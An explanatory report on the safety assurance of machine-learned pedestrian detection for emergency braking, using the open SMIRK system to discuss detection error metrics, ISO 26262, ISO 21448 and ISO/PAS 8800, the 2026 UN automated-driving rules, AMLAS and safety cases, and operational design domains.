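# Assuring machine-learned perception and braking functions in vehicles with context-based requirements

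## What a learned perception function does and what can go wrong with it

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes by itself when a collision is close. To brake for pedestrians, it needs software that can tell a person from a traffic cone, and manufacturers increasingly obtain that software by training a neural network on labelled images. A learned perception function is software that engineers train on data to report what is around the vehicle. Assuring it means gathering enough evidence, and building a good enough argument on that evidence, to justify using it on the road. Such functions are now common. In the European Union, AEB that detects pedestrians became mandatory on every newly registered car and van on 7 July 2026, according to The Brake Report's *International Brake Recall Monitor July 2026* (2026).

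SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that anyone can inspect from end to end. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it with Swedish industry partners because researchers lacked an open system of this kind with a safety argument (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). It brakes a simulated Audi A4 on simulated country roads. RISE, a Swedish research institute, keeps the code in its *SMIRK* repository, with a warning against any use in a real vehicle. The training data are also public (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, *SMIRK*, 2022). The detector was a small off-the-shelf network even in 2022, so SMIRK is useful for its method, and its scores do not show how well current detectors perform.

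### From radar echo to brakes

Suppose the car is travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second), the top speed in SMIRK's design, and a person is standing on the road ahead. The radar detects an object and measures how fast the gap is closing. SMIRK's code uses this to calculate the time to collision (TTC), the seconds until impact if car and object keep their present motion. The camera software is used only when the TTC falls below 4 seconds, which in this case happens about 78 metres from the person.

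SMIRK now sends the latest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, to the pedestrian detector, a YOLOv5 network. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the result goes to a safety cage, a run-time check that rejects input unlike the training data before the car acts on it. The cage contains a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the patch of image around the detected object into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on the same images as the detector, so it rebuilds familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, and a large difference between original and copy marks the input as suspect. SMIRK skips this comparison for objects closer than 10 metres, because the autoencoder proved unreliable at that range. A few hand-written rules then check that the detection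 is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the object passes, SMIRK brakes at full force.

The detector examines only objects that the radar has detected, and everything after the detector can cancel braking but cannot start it. Each check that engineers add against unwanted braking therefore also adds a way for the vehicle to fail to brake for a real person.

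Borg and colleagues call the two resulting hazards the missed pedestrian and ghost braking, which is emergency braking when no collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Ghost braking is dangerous because the driver behind has little time to react. *Forward Collision Avoidance System May Activate Brakes Unexpectedly* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, acknowledges a recall of up to 421,078 Hyundai vehicles whose front-camera software may apply the brakes prematurely. Consumer Reports found that Hyundai had received 376 reports by late April 2026, including reports of four injuries and of four crashes in which another vehicle ran into the back of a Hyundai. NHTSA names the camera software as the source, so the fault could lie in a trained network or in the ordinary code around it. On 1 July 2026, according to The Brake Report, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of similar complaints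 about "phantom braking" in Teslas without a recall.

### How engineers count a detector's errors

A detector outputs a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it has found, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Engineers choose a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. The score should not be read as the probability that the detection is right. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the supplier Bosch, warns that networks' confidence is typically poorly calibrated.

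*A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, 2020) illustrates the effect of changing the confidence threshold with a detector that draws 24 boxes on seven images containing 15 objects. With the threshold at 48%, 14 boxes remain and 6 of them are right. Accepting all 24 finds just one more object and adds nine false alarms. SMIRK's threshold is 0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1. Borg and colleagues chose it to hold false alarms to about one per thousand images on their validation data, and the number of misses followed from that choice.

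To judge whether a box is right, engineers compare it with the ground truth, the box that a correct label gives. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Suppose the true box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the union is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. If the error is 20 pixels, the overlap shrinks to 2,000, the union grows to 6,000, and the IoU drops to 0.33. SMIRK uses a common pass mark of 0.5, so the first box counts as a true positive and the second as a false positive, even though both overlap the same person.

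A false positive is a detection that matches no real object well enough, and a false negative, or miss, is an object that is present but not detected. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) sets out the usual rule, which counts any object without a matching detection as a false negative. Under that rule the 20-pixel error counts twice, as a false positive for the badly placed box and a false negative for the pedestrian under it. Borg and colleagues count a false negative only when the detector draws no box at all. SMIRK's miss rate can therefore be lower than under the usual rule, but not higher, and comparing it with another detector's requires recounting the misses under the same rule.

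A true negative in object detection would be a box that the detector correctly did not draw, and Padilla and colleagues point out that every image has infinitely many of these. The false positive rate, which divides false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives, therefore has no usable denominator. SMIRK's developers count false positives per image instead. Two common measures, precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that it finds), also avoid the problem.

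None of these counts measures whether the car brakes correctly. Borg and colleagues show two boxes with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4 that are both false positives under the formal definition, even though both are on a real pedestrian. If that person had been on a collision course, braking would have been right. Newcomers to the project found this baffling ("how can a detected pedestrian ever be a FP?"), and the team eventually reserved "false positive" for the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for what the car does.

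### Why nobody can write the complete specification

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, is based on the assumption that engineers can state fully what a component must do and then check each design step against that statement. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out that learned perception breaks this assumption, and asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?"

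No one can specify in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian. Even with only 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of different images that SMIRK's modest camera could produce has about 870,000 digits. The ones that contain a pedestrian cannot be listed, and no one has a rule that would sort them. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that human categories like this one need examples as well as rules, and they infer that machine learning may be the only way to build such a function. If they are right, the missing specification is the reason for using a trained network, and more diligence would not supply it.

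A learned perception function's behaviour comes from its training data, which is only a finite sample of what the car will meet. The data may include too few dangerous situations, since these are often rare. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets. A detector trained on such data would generally class the rider as a pedestrian, although nobody specified that it should. They add that two networks can score equally well on the measure that guided their training and still have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

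Engineers can still write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggest specifying that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which lets engineers filter out some false positives, and SMIRK's rule about flying is of the same type. Engineers can also state a broad requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to the harm it should prevent. The difficulty lies between the broad requirement and these specific rules, where an ordinary program would have a detailed design.

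Written requirements can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. The interviewees described requirements that kept changing as teams retrained models, changed sensors or faced new rules, while documents and tests lagged behind. One said that crash-avoidance tests used to come only from Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, but that each country now adjusts them. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often written requirements and software diverge, or how much harm results, but they suggest that teams should expect to keep revising a specification.

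### What an average hides

Even a high score on a large test does not make up for these problems, because the score averages over conditions, and how often a detector fails depends on those conditions. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, yet in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but by practically nothing on dark roads.

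IIHS then drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the track in the dark, and varied the dummy's clothes and the light on the crosswalk. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The other two cars hit it in more than four runs out of five. The table gives their average speed reduction on low beams.

| Car and added light | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
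|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for a dummy in the reflective strips that road workers wear so that drivers will notice them. Clothing and lighting also interact. The Honda CR-V did better in more light when the dummy wore black, but when the dummy wore white, it did worse at 20 lux than at 10. An engineer who varied one condition at a time could easily miss this. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's own night-time test, which uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. These results are for whole cars, so they do not isolate the detector, and IIHS does not know why the strips caused trouble.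 The Subaru's results at least show that the task was feasible.

SMIRK has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its detector misses an unusually large share of pedestrians who are cut off by the edge of the image, but there are too few such images to affect the average. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard scores also give a distant pedestrian the same weight as one just in front of the bumper.

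### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a missed detection matters depends on whether a human driver is also watching the road. A driver assistance system helps a human who remains the driver, whereas an automated driving system performs the whole driving task, including avoiding crashes, while it is engaged. The engineering body SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation "Driver Support Systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "Automated Driving Systems", as Autonomous Vehicle International reported when SAE revised the terms.

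SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes emergency braking from these levels because it does not perform any of the driving task on a sustained basis. Borg and colleagues label SMIRK Level 1, which does not fit that definition. SMIRK is an active safety system that supports a driver, and the driver's presence changes the safety argument. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has almost no chance to undo the braking if SMIRK reacts to something that isn't there. A driverless taxi with the same detector would have no driver to brake when the detector misses a pedestrian, so evidence that is good enough for SMIRK would not be good enough for the taxi.

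### Working without a complete specification

Engineers can state where the function has to work, and how well, even if they cannot define a pedestrian. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and road users, in which a driving function is designed to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small, covering only country roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. The content or threshold of a context-based requirement depends on such conditions. Unlike "detect pedestrians", SMIRK's limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres is a context-based requirement.

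Even a small ODD contains more situations than anyone can test. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls validation of the complete domain impossible and gives this as a reason for run-time checks like SMIRK's cage. The evidence is therefore always partial, and someone has to argue in a safety case that it is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. SMIRK's safety case covers only the machine-learned part, and RISE assumes that the rest of the development satisfies ISO 26262.

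The work runs roughly in this order, though a bad test result can send engineers back to any earlier step:

1. Describe the operating context.
2. Look for hazards in that context and derive requirements from them.
3. Work out which detection errors raise the risk of a crash.
4. Specify the data, then train and test the detector.
5. Generate scenarios and test the whole braking system in them.
6. Measure how much of the context the tests have covered.
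7. Check that results from the simulator hold on the road.
8. Repeat whatever a change in the software, the vehicle or the traffic has put in doubt.

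## The standards, and the safety case they ask for

No single standard covers everything that can go wrong with a braking function like SMIRK's, so three international standards each cover part of the problem. Two example failures help show where each standard applies. In the first, a memory fault in the brake controller makes a car brake at full force on an empty road. In the second, every part works as designed, but the detector does not recognise a person wearing reflective strips, and the car drives on. The second example is based on IIHS's night-time tests, but the detector's role is an assumption.

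### When a part fails

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, including random hardware failures and design mistakes. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the function could cause harm, and rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, the probability of the driving situation, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and a higher level requires more rigorous engineering. Events below level A are rated QM (quality management), which means the manufacturer's normal quality procedures are enough.

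Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reprint the standard's lookup table. When none of the ratings is zero, it amounts to adding up the three class numbers:

An S + E + C total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and 6 or less gives QM.

Suppose engineers rate the braking fault S2, because a following car could cause severe injuries, E4, because drivers have a car behind them every day, and C3, because nobody has time to react. The ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. The engineers would then need, for example, a check that detects corrupted memory, and tests that deliberately corrupt memory to confirm that the check works.

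None of this helps the person wearing reflective strips, because the camera, processor and program all behave as designed, so there is no malfunction for the analysis to find.

### When nothing is broken

ISO 21448 covers that case. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means avoiding harm from a function's limitations when nothing is broken. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain that the limitation can lie in what the technology can do or in what the engineers specified. It leads to hazardous behaviour only under a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes it. In the example, the limitation is a detector that has learned too little about unusual clothing, and the triggering condition is a person in reflective strips on a dark road.

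The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones by testing and by driving on real roads, and each one they find becomes a known scenario. IIHS's experiment made reflective strips a known scenario for any manufacturer that had not already tested its system with them.

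Nobody can count the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown, so engineers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for making this argument. One requires the new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces, and another requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks. Engineers then turn the chosen principle into measurable targets for simulation, track tests and road tests.

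A hazard with a low rating under ISO 26262 may still require further analysis under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show this with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated its unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis of the same feature found a hazard rated S2 and C2, in which perception software wrongly judges the road suitable and the driver lets go. Under ISO 26262's table, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is low. ISO 21448 still requires a closer look at the remaining risk, because both severity and controllability are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is too high without measuring it, so their example cannot show how often a QM rating hides a serious perception hazard.

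### What the AI standard adds

ISO 21448 requires engineers to address cases where the system misses a person, but it gives little guidance on how to train a network that will not miss one. Skoglund and colleagues find that neither it nor ISO 26262 gives specific guidance on two properties of AI, namely that engineers cannot inspect a network's reasoning and that its behaviour depends on its training data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses both properties. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full international standard needs.

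ISO/PAS 8800 applies to trained models and to the AI system around them, while ordinary software stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. SMIRK is older than ISO/PAS 8800, but its pedestrian detector and the autoencoder in its safety cage would come under ISO/PAS 8800, and its time-to-collision calculation and the rule that rejects detections of flying pedestrians under ISO 26262.

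Engineers start at the vehicle level, using the hazard analysis to derive a safety requirement for the whole braking function. They divide this requirement among the function's parts, including the AI system, and then refine the AI system's share into measurable properties. A requirement to brake for pedestrians at night might become a maximum miss rate for people in reflective clothing at a given distance, and engineers would then need suitable images to train and test the system.

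Skoglund and colleagues give three reasons why the AI system may be unable to meet its requirement: suitable data are hard to find, the network does not cope with new conditions, or the evidence is too weak to justify confidence. In that case, the engineers have to change the design of the larger system. They can add a different type of sensor, build in redundancy, or restrict the operating conditions, as with SMIRK's limitation to daylight.

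Another option is to add a simple monitor that keeps a complex component's output within safe limits, so most of the strict requirements apply to the monitor. Skoglund and colleagues use one in their case study of an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. They warn that a monitor can take over all the safety requirements only if it can intervene however the complex component fails. SMIRK's safety cage does not meet this condition because it can only cancel braking. It also relies on a trained network that needs assurance too.

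The document concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. It also has no specific guidelines for AI-based software tools, so a team that labels its training images with such a tool needs guidance from another source. None of the three standards sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so each team has to derive and defend its own.

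### Standards for vehicles that drive themselves

ISO/TS 5083 brings these standards together for automated driving systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overall framework, particularly for SAE Levels 3 and 4, where engineers can no longer count on a driver to prevent a crash. It covers both the braking fault and the missed person, but only in vehicles of that kind. Removing the driver also changes the ratings. If a missed pedestrian counts as C2 in a car with an attentive driver and C3 in a driverless one, the sum rises by one, and an ASIL B hazard becomes ASIL C.

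UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, is built around the safety case. It lists subjects the case must address but sets no pass marks, leaving the manufacturer to justify each claim. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, checked nine standards and laws against five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, heavy computing demands, opacity, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. By their assessment, only UL 4600 addresses all five. Their comparison records whether a document deals with a weakness, but not how well.

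### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have adopted the same approach. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put the regulation into national law.

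Both require a manufacturer to submit a safety case. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, the case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system and have independent auditors examine it. This system consists of the organisation and procedures for managing safety from development until after the vehicles are in use. Other provisions cover the credibility of simulators and the monitoring of vehicles in service.

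The requirements for driving itself are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no numerical performance thresholds. In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules told the forum that they depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. His remarks appear in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

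The general benchmark is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Draft guidance from July 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark, with no presumption that one approach is better than the others. One company might compare crash rates with those of human drivers, while another might model how soon an attentive driver would brake in each scenario. The two methods could lead to different conclusions about the same vehicle, so the outcome depends heavily on the authority that reviews the case.

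Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. An earlier regulation, on automated lane keeping, followed the same timetable. The United Nations (2020) gave notice of it on 22 July 2020, and it was in force on 22 January 2021. News reports differ on when the new rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly one month after adoption, while a UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027, which the formal notice supports for Regulation 185.

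The global technical regulation has no such date. It entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but has no effect in a country until that country adopts it. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts a national process and must notify the UN forum if it concludes that it cannot incorporate the rules.

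Both sets of rules apply only from SAE Level 3 upwards, so they do not cover assisted driving. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help a driver to steer and maintain speed (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans, and the United States has its own braking rule. A manufacturer that put a system like SMIRK into a car with a driver would therefore not need to submit the safety case that the new rules require.

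A network that kept learning on the road would soon differ from the one the authority had examined. The forum addressed this in 2024 by recommending against AI updates that significantly change a certified function without renewed certification, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). Later UN material on AI, also on GlobalAutoRegs, states more explicitly that regulated safety systems do not train in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update.

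Some of the framework is unfinished. According to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the official guidance is scheduled for adoption in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 should enter into force. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Japan has proposed examining whether "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own rules. Such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector whose misses an assessor could count.

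### The six stages of AMLAS

The standards and UN rules leave manufacturers much freedom in how they build a safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part that concerns a learned component. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK. AMLAS has six stages and 34 artefacts, which are the documents, datasets, models and records that the stages use or produce. Twelve of these are an argument template and a finished argument for each stage. The table lists the other 22.

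| Stage | Artefacts besides the template and the argument | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the learned component; safety requirements allocated to the component | 7 |
| 2. Requirements | Machine learning safety requirements; results of validating them | 4 |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development data; internal test data; verification data; record of how the team produced the data; results of validating the data | 9 |
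| 4. Model learning | Development log; trained model; internal test results | 5 |
| 5. Verification | Verification results; verification log | 4 |
| 6. Deployment | Log of erroneous behaviour; operational scenarios; integration test results | 5 |

The scoping stage defines the component's role in the vehicle. In SMIRK, the detector's role is to identify pedestrians once the radar reports that a collision is close. Stage 2 turns that role into testable requirements, such as a maximum miss rate, and calls for evidence that they are the right ones.

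Stage 3 produces three separate sets of data: development, internal test and verification. In stage 4 the developers train the network on the development data, compare versions of it on the internal test data, and record their decisions. They keep the verification data apart until stage 5, when the finished network is tested on it, because a network that has been adjusted to do well on certain images can no longer be tested fairly on them. Stage 6 tests the network inside the complete system, where a correct detection can still arrive too late to be useful.

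Safety engineers often draw the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which broad claims branch into narrower ones until each branch ends in evidence. In simplified form, one branch of SMIRK's argument runs as follows:

1. The pedestrian detector is safe enough for SMIRK's operational design domain.
2. It is safe enough because it meets its safety requirements, one of which is to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
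3. It meets this requirement on images that played no part in its development.
4. The evidence is the miss rate in the verification results, together with the log of how the team carried out the tests.

This branch depends on stage 2 to show that 7% is a suitable limit, and on stage 3 to show that the verification images represent the operational design domain in the top claim. If either argument fails, a miss rate below 7% is very weak evidence of safety.

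### How a reviewer tests the argument

A reviewer checks each step for assumptions that nobody has defended. In SMIRK's branch, the step from a 7% miss rate to a safe detector needs particular care. If misses were independent, the probability of missing a person in five successive images would be at most 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million, and misses would rarely delay braking for long. But successive images show the same person in the same clothes, so the misses may not be independent. A detector that always missed 7% of people, and never missed anyone else, would also meet the limit, yet the car would never brake for those people. SMIRK has a separate requirement for sequences of five images, which addresses part of the problem, but a reviewer would have to reject the step if the 7% limit were its only support.

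The evidence may also support a different claim from the one the argument makes. For example, the Honda CR-V's "advanced" night-time rating supports a claim about pedestrians dressed like the test dummies, but not about pedestrians at night in general. Similarly, a reader who did not know SMIRK's narrow definition of a miss would take its miss rate to be stronger evidence than it is.

Two pieces of evidence can look independent when they are not. SMIRK's training and verification images come from the same simulator. If the simulated pedestrians differ from real ones in a way that affects the detector, the verification test will not reveal it, however carefully the team kept the two sets of images apart. Images from a real camera would help reveal the difference, but more images from that simulator would not.

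Assessors also need to be independent, because developers tend to overlook weaknesses in their own work. ISO 26262 requires assessors to be more independent of the development team as the ASIL rises. Under the new UN rules, Sidley reports, an authority can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests when the documents do not convince it. This matters because a reviewer who has only the team's log cannot check that the team never trained on the verification images. Any reviewer can repeat SMIRK's tests, but few outsiders could repeat those of a commercial system.

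A well-drawn diagram does not prevent these faults. Chen and colleagues point out that Goal Structuring Notation covers how to arrange an argument but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. A case written this way is likely to include reasons for the decision and omit reasons against it.

Assurance 2.0, a framework developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to counter this bias. Developers must look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and record them in the case next to the claim. They must then answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk. The framework also uses "side claims" to justify the step from one claim to the next. In SMIRK's branch, a side claim would be that misses do not concentrate on particular people.

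SMIRK's results include a defeater, the high miss rate for people cut off by the edge of the image. To answer it, the developers could show that such people are not yet in the car's path, or that they come fully into view early enough for the car to brake. If they could show neither, they would have to improve the detector, narrow the claim or accept the risk in writing.

### The criticism that AMLAS stops too early

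Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, object that AMLAS concentrates on development. They grant that it supports monitoring after release, but argue that it does not fully address systems that learn or adapt while in use. They also find it laborious because engineers must produce unfamiliar kinds of evidence, largely by hand.

The point about learning in use matters less for vehicles than it might elsewhere. Under the UN's approach, a network does not train on the road, and a retrained network is a new version that needs a new assessment. A team can repeat the AMLAS stages for each version. This is a lot of work if versions are frequent, but the method still works.

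The objection is stronger for networks that stay the same while the traffic around them changes. When electric scooters become common in a city, the verification data no longer represent its streets, and the data argument from stage 3, which was sound when the team wrote it, becomes wrong. The last stage of AMLAS includes a log of erroneous behaviour, but the log helps only if someone uses it to reopen the earlier arguments.

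Under Assurance 2.0, developers extend and correct the safety case throughout a system's life, and they would add a new type of road user as a new defeater. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. This standard is very demanding for perception on public roads, where such information keeps arriving. Developers may be able to meet it for a narrow claim about one version of a system in one set of conditions, but it is hard to see how they could meet it for a claim as broad as "detects pedestrians".

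Chen and colleagues see gaps in Assurance 2.0 as well. It lacks a standard way to break a broad claim into smaller ones, so developers cannot easily tell whether they have missed something, and it offers too little guidance on measuring confidence and handling remaining doubts. They propose a template that divides the work into three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment. Within each phase, developers work through six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "measurement", for instance, a team using the template for SMIRK would have to consider how it counts a miss. The headings can direct developers to areas they might have neglected, but developers still have to recognise the problems themselves.

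## Describing the operating context

The top claim in SMIRK's safety argument is that the pedestrian detector is safe enough for its operational design domain (ODD), so any vagueness in the description of that domain makes the claim vague too. A typical example is "clear weather", which the engineer who chooses training images, the tester and the assessor may each interpret differently.

### Attributes, ranges and exclusions

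The British specification PAS 1883 (BSI, 2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) supply a common vocabulary for operating conditions, which both sort into three groups. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as the type of road, its lanes, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather and light. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed. Each group has finer attributes, and an ODD specifies which values of each the function accepts. ISO intends its standard mainly for Level 3 and 4 systems, but the vocabulary also works for a driver-support function like SMIRK.

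An entry in the operational design domain (ODD) can be a permitted range (0 to 70 km/h), a list of permitted values (asphalt only) or an exclusion (no snow). The ODD also has to state whether conditions it does not mention are allowed. If it excludes rain and snow but omits fog, one reader may assume that fog is allowed and another that it is forbidden.

A list of separate ranges cannot express how conditions depend on each other. Suppose a team permits speeds up to 70 km/h and rain up to 5 mm per hour. These ranges allow 70 km/h in the heaviest permitted rain, even if the team meant drivers to slow down in the wet. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes an ODD's taxonomy (its parameters and their ranges) from its ontology (the relations between them). The paper argues that the ranges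 are often obvious, but the relations can be almost impossible to define in advance, especially if they involve something as complex as weather.

### What SMIRK's limits buy

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK before ISO 34503 appeared and based its ODD on an older taxonomy from NHTSA. They chose ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case. The table lists the main limits and how each one helps the later argument.

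| Limit in SMIRK's ODD | What the later argument gains |
|---|---|
| Single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, a gravel shoulder and open green fields | The data need few backgrounds, and pedestrians have little to hide behind |
| Car travels at 70 km/h or less | The distance at which the detector must recognise a person has an upper bound |
| No other traffic | No vehicle blocks the camera's view of the pedestrian |
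| At most one pedestrian | The data and tests need no groups, and nobody stands hidden behind someone else |
| Pedestrian stands still, or moves in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h | The pedestrian's motion fits the assumption behind the time-to-collision calculation |
| Clear daytime weather, sun overhead, headlights off | The argument need not cover darkness, rain or glare from a low sun |
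| No dirt on the sensors | The argument need not cover a smeared lens |

An ODD helps determine numerical requirements; for example, its speed limit affects the distance that SMIRK's accuracy requirement must cover. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's 4-second rule means it starts using the camera about 78 metres from a standing person, within the 80 metres its accuracy requirement covers. At 90 km/h, it would start using the camera at 100 metres, where it has no accuracy target.

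The limits also act in combination, which creates a gap that checking them one at a time would miss. A pedestrian may run towards the car at almost 15 km/h, which raises the closing speed to about 85 km/h and the distance to 94 metres. The detector then has no accuracy target for roughly the first 0.6 seconds. This does little harm, because a car decelerating at 7 m/s² stops from 70 km/h in about 27 metres.

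Two of the limits are hard to reconcile with the rest of the safety case. The ODD excludes other traffic, so no car could hit SMIRK from behind, yet Borg and colleagues still rate ghost braking as possibly fatal. That rating is prudent, since a real car cannot keep others off the road. Their summary of the ODD also excludes all objects except the pedestrian, so SMIRK would have nothing to mistake for a person. But their data specification lists cones, boxes and other simple shapes as objects that can appear in the ODD. The ODD itself should include these shapes, because otherwise the tests for ghost braking take place outside the domain that the safety claim covers.

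Other restrictions appear only in the requirements and the data specification. SMIRK is not designed to recognise people who are sitting or lying on the road. Its developers took the pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue rather than from traffic observations or accident statistics. The catalogue contains men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and sweatshirts, and male road workers. The wording of the ODD includes girls and female road workers as pedestrians, but the data contain neither.

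### Experts writing from the top down

One project team produced SMIRK's ODD, detector and tests, and its members could settle doubts among themselves. In the car industry, carmakers and their suppliers often divide this work. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences of this division from the viewpoint of a company that supplies sensor systems. Veoneer was the industrial partner for the master's thesis behind the study, *Deriving Contextual Definition and Requirements from Use Cases of Autonomous Drive* (Linder and Subbiah, 2021).

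The researchers interviewed 13 people for about an hour each: seven at suppliers, four at three carmakers, one at a research company and one at the Swedish Transport Administration. They grouped the answers into themes and asked four of the interviewees to vote on them. The published results include only the problems that a majority of the four recognised.

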